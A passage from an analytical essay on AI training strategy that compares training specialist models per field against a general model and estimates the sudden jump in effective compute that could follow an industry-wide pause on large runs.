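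Training specialists first is a good choice if skills transfer poorly between fields. The waiting rule treats the larger budget as one indivisible job, but split across a thousand fields it comes to 8×10^24 FLOP each. That is less than 1% of GPT-6 Astra's training compute, or at most about 6% after the correction for inefficient chips. A developer could start with the most valuable fields today, sell the results and use the income to train the rest on better hardware. The specialists' recordings could later help train a general agent, as similar recordings did for Gato. But if skills transfer well, the developer will have paid to teach the same ones many times.

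Most developers will combine several of these approaches, since a company can run a medium-sized model, fund a research team and commission new tasks at the same time. But all of them draw on the same budget, so a developer has to decide which shortage it expects to face first.

### A jump after a pause

A long wait by the whole industry could make later progress more sudden. If developers stopped large runs for three years while chip sales and research continued at recent rates, the compute available for a run might grow 2.5-fold a year and algorithms might improve threefold a year. The first large run after the pause would then have about 420 times the effective compute of the last one before it. Without the pause, the same increase would come in yearly steps of 7.5-fold, and people would have time to study each new generation of models before the next. This worry is often called a hardware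 overhang, though in this example algorithms contribute more to the jump (27-fold) than compute does (about 16-fold).

The actual jump would probably be smaller. Companies buy chips largely because they expect new models to earn money, so a long pause would reduce chip sales. Researchers would also have trouble recognising algorithms that work best at a large scale. If only one developer waited, there would be no industry-wide jump, because its competitors would keep training. If the whole industry paused, it could avoid the jump by scaling up its runs gradually afterwards, but each developer would have a reason to go straight to the largest run it could afford.
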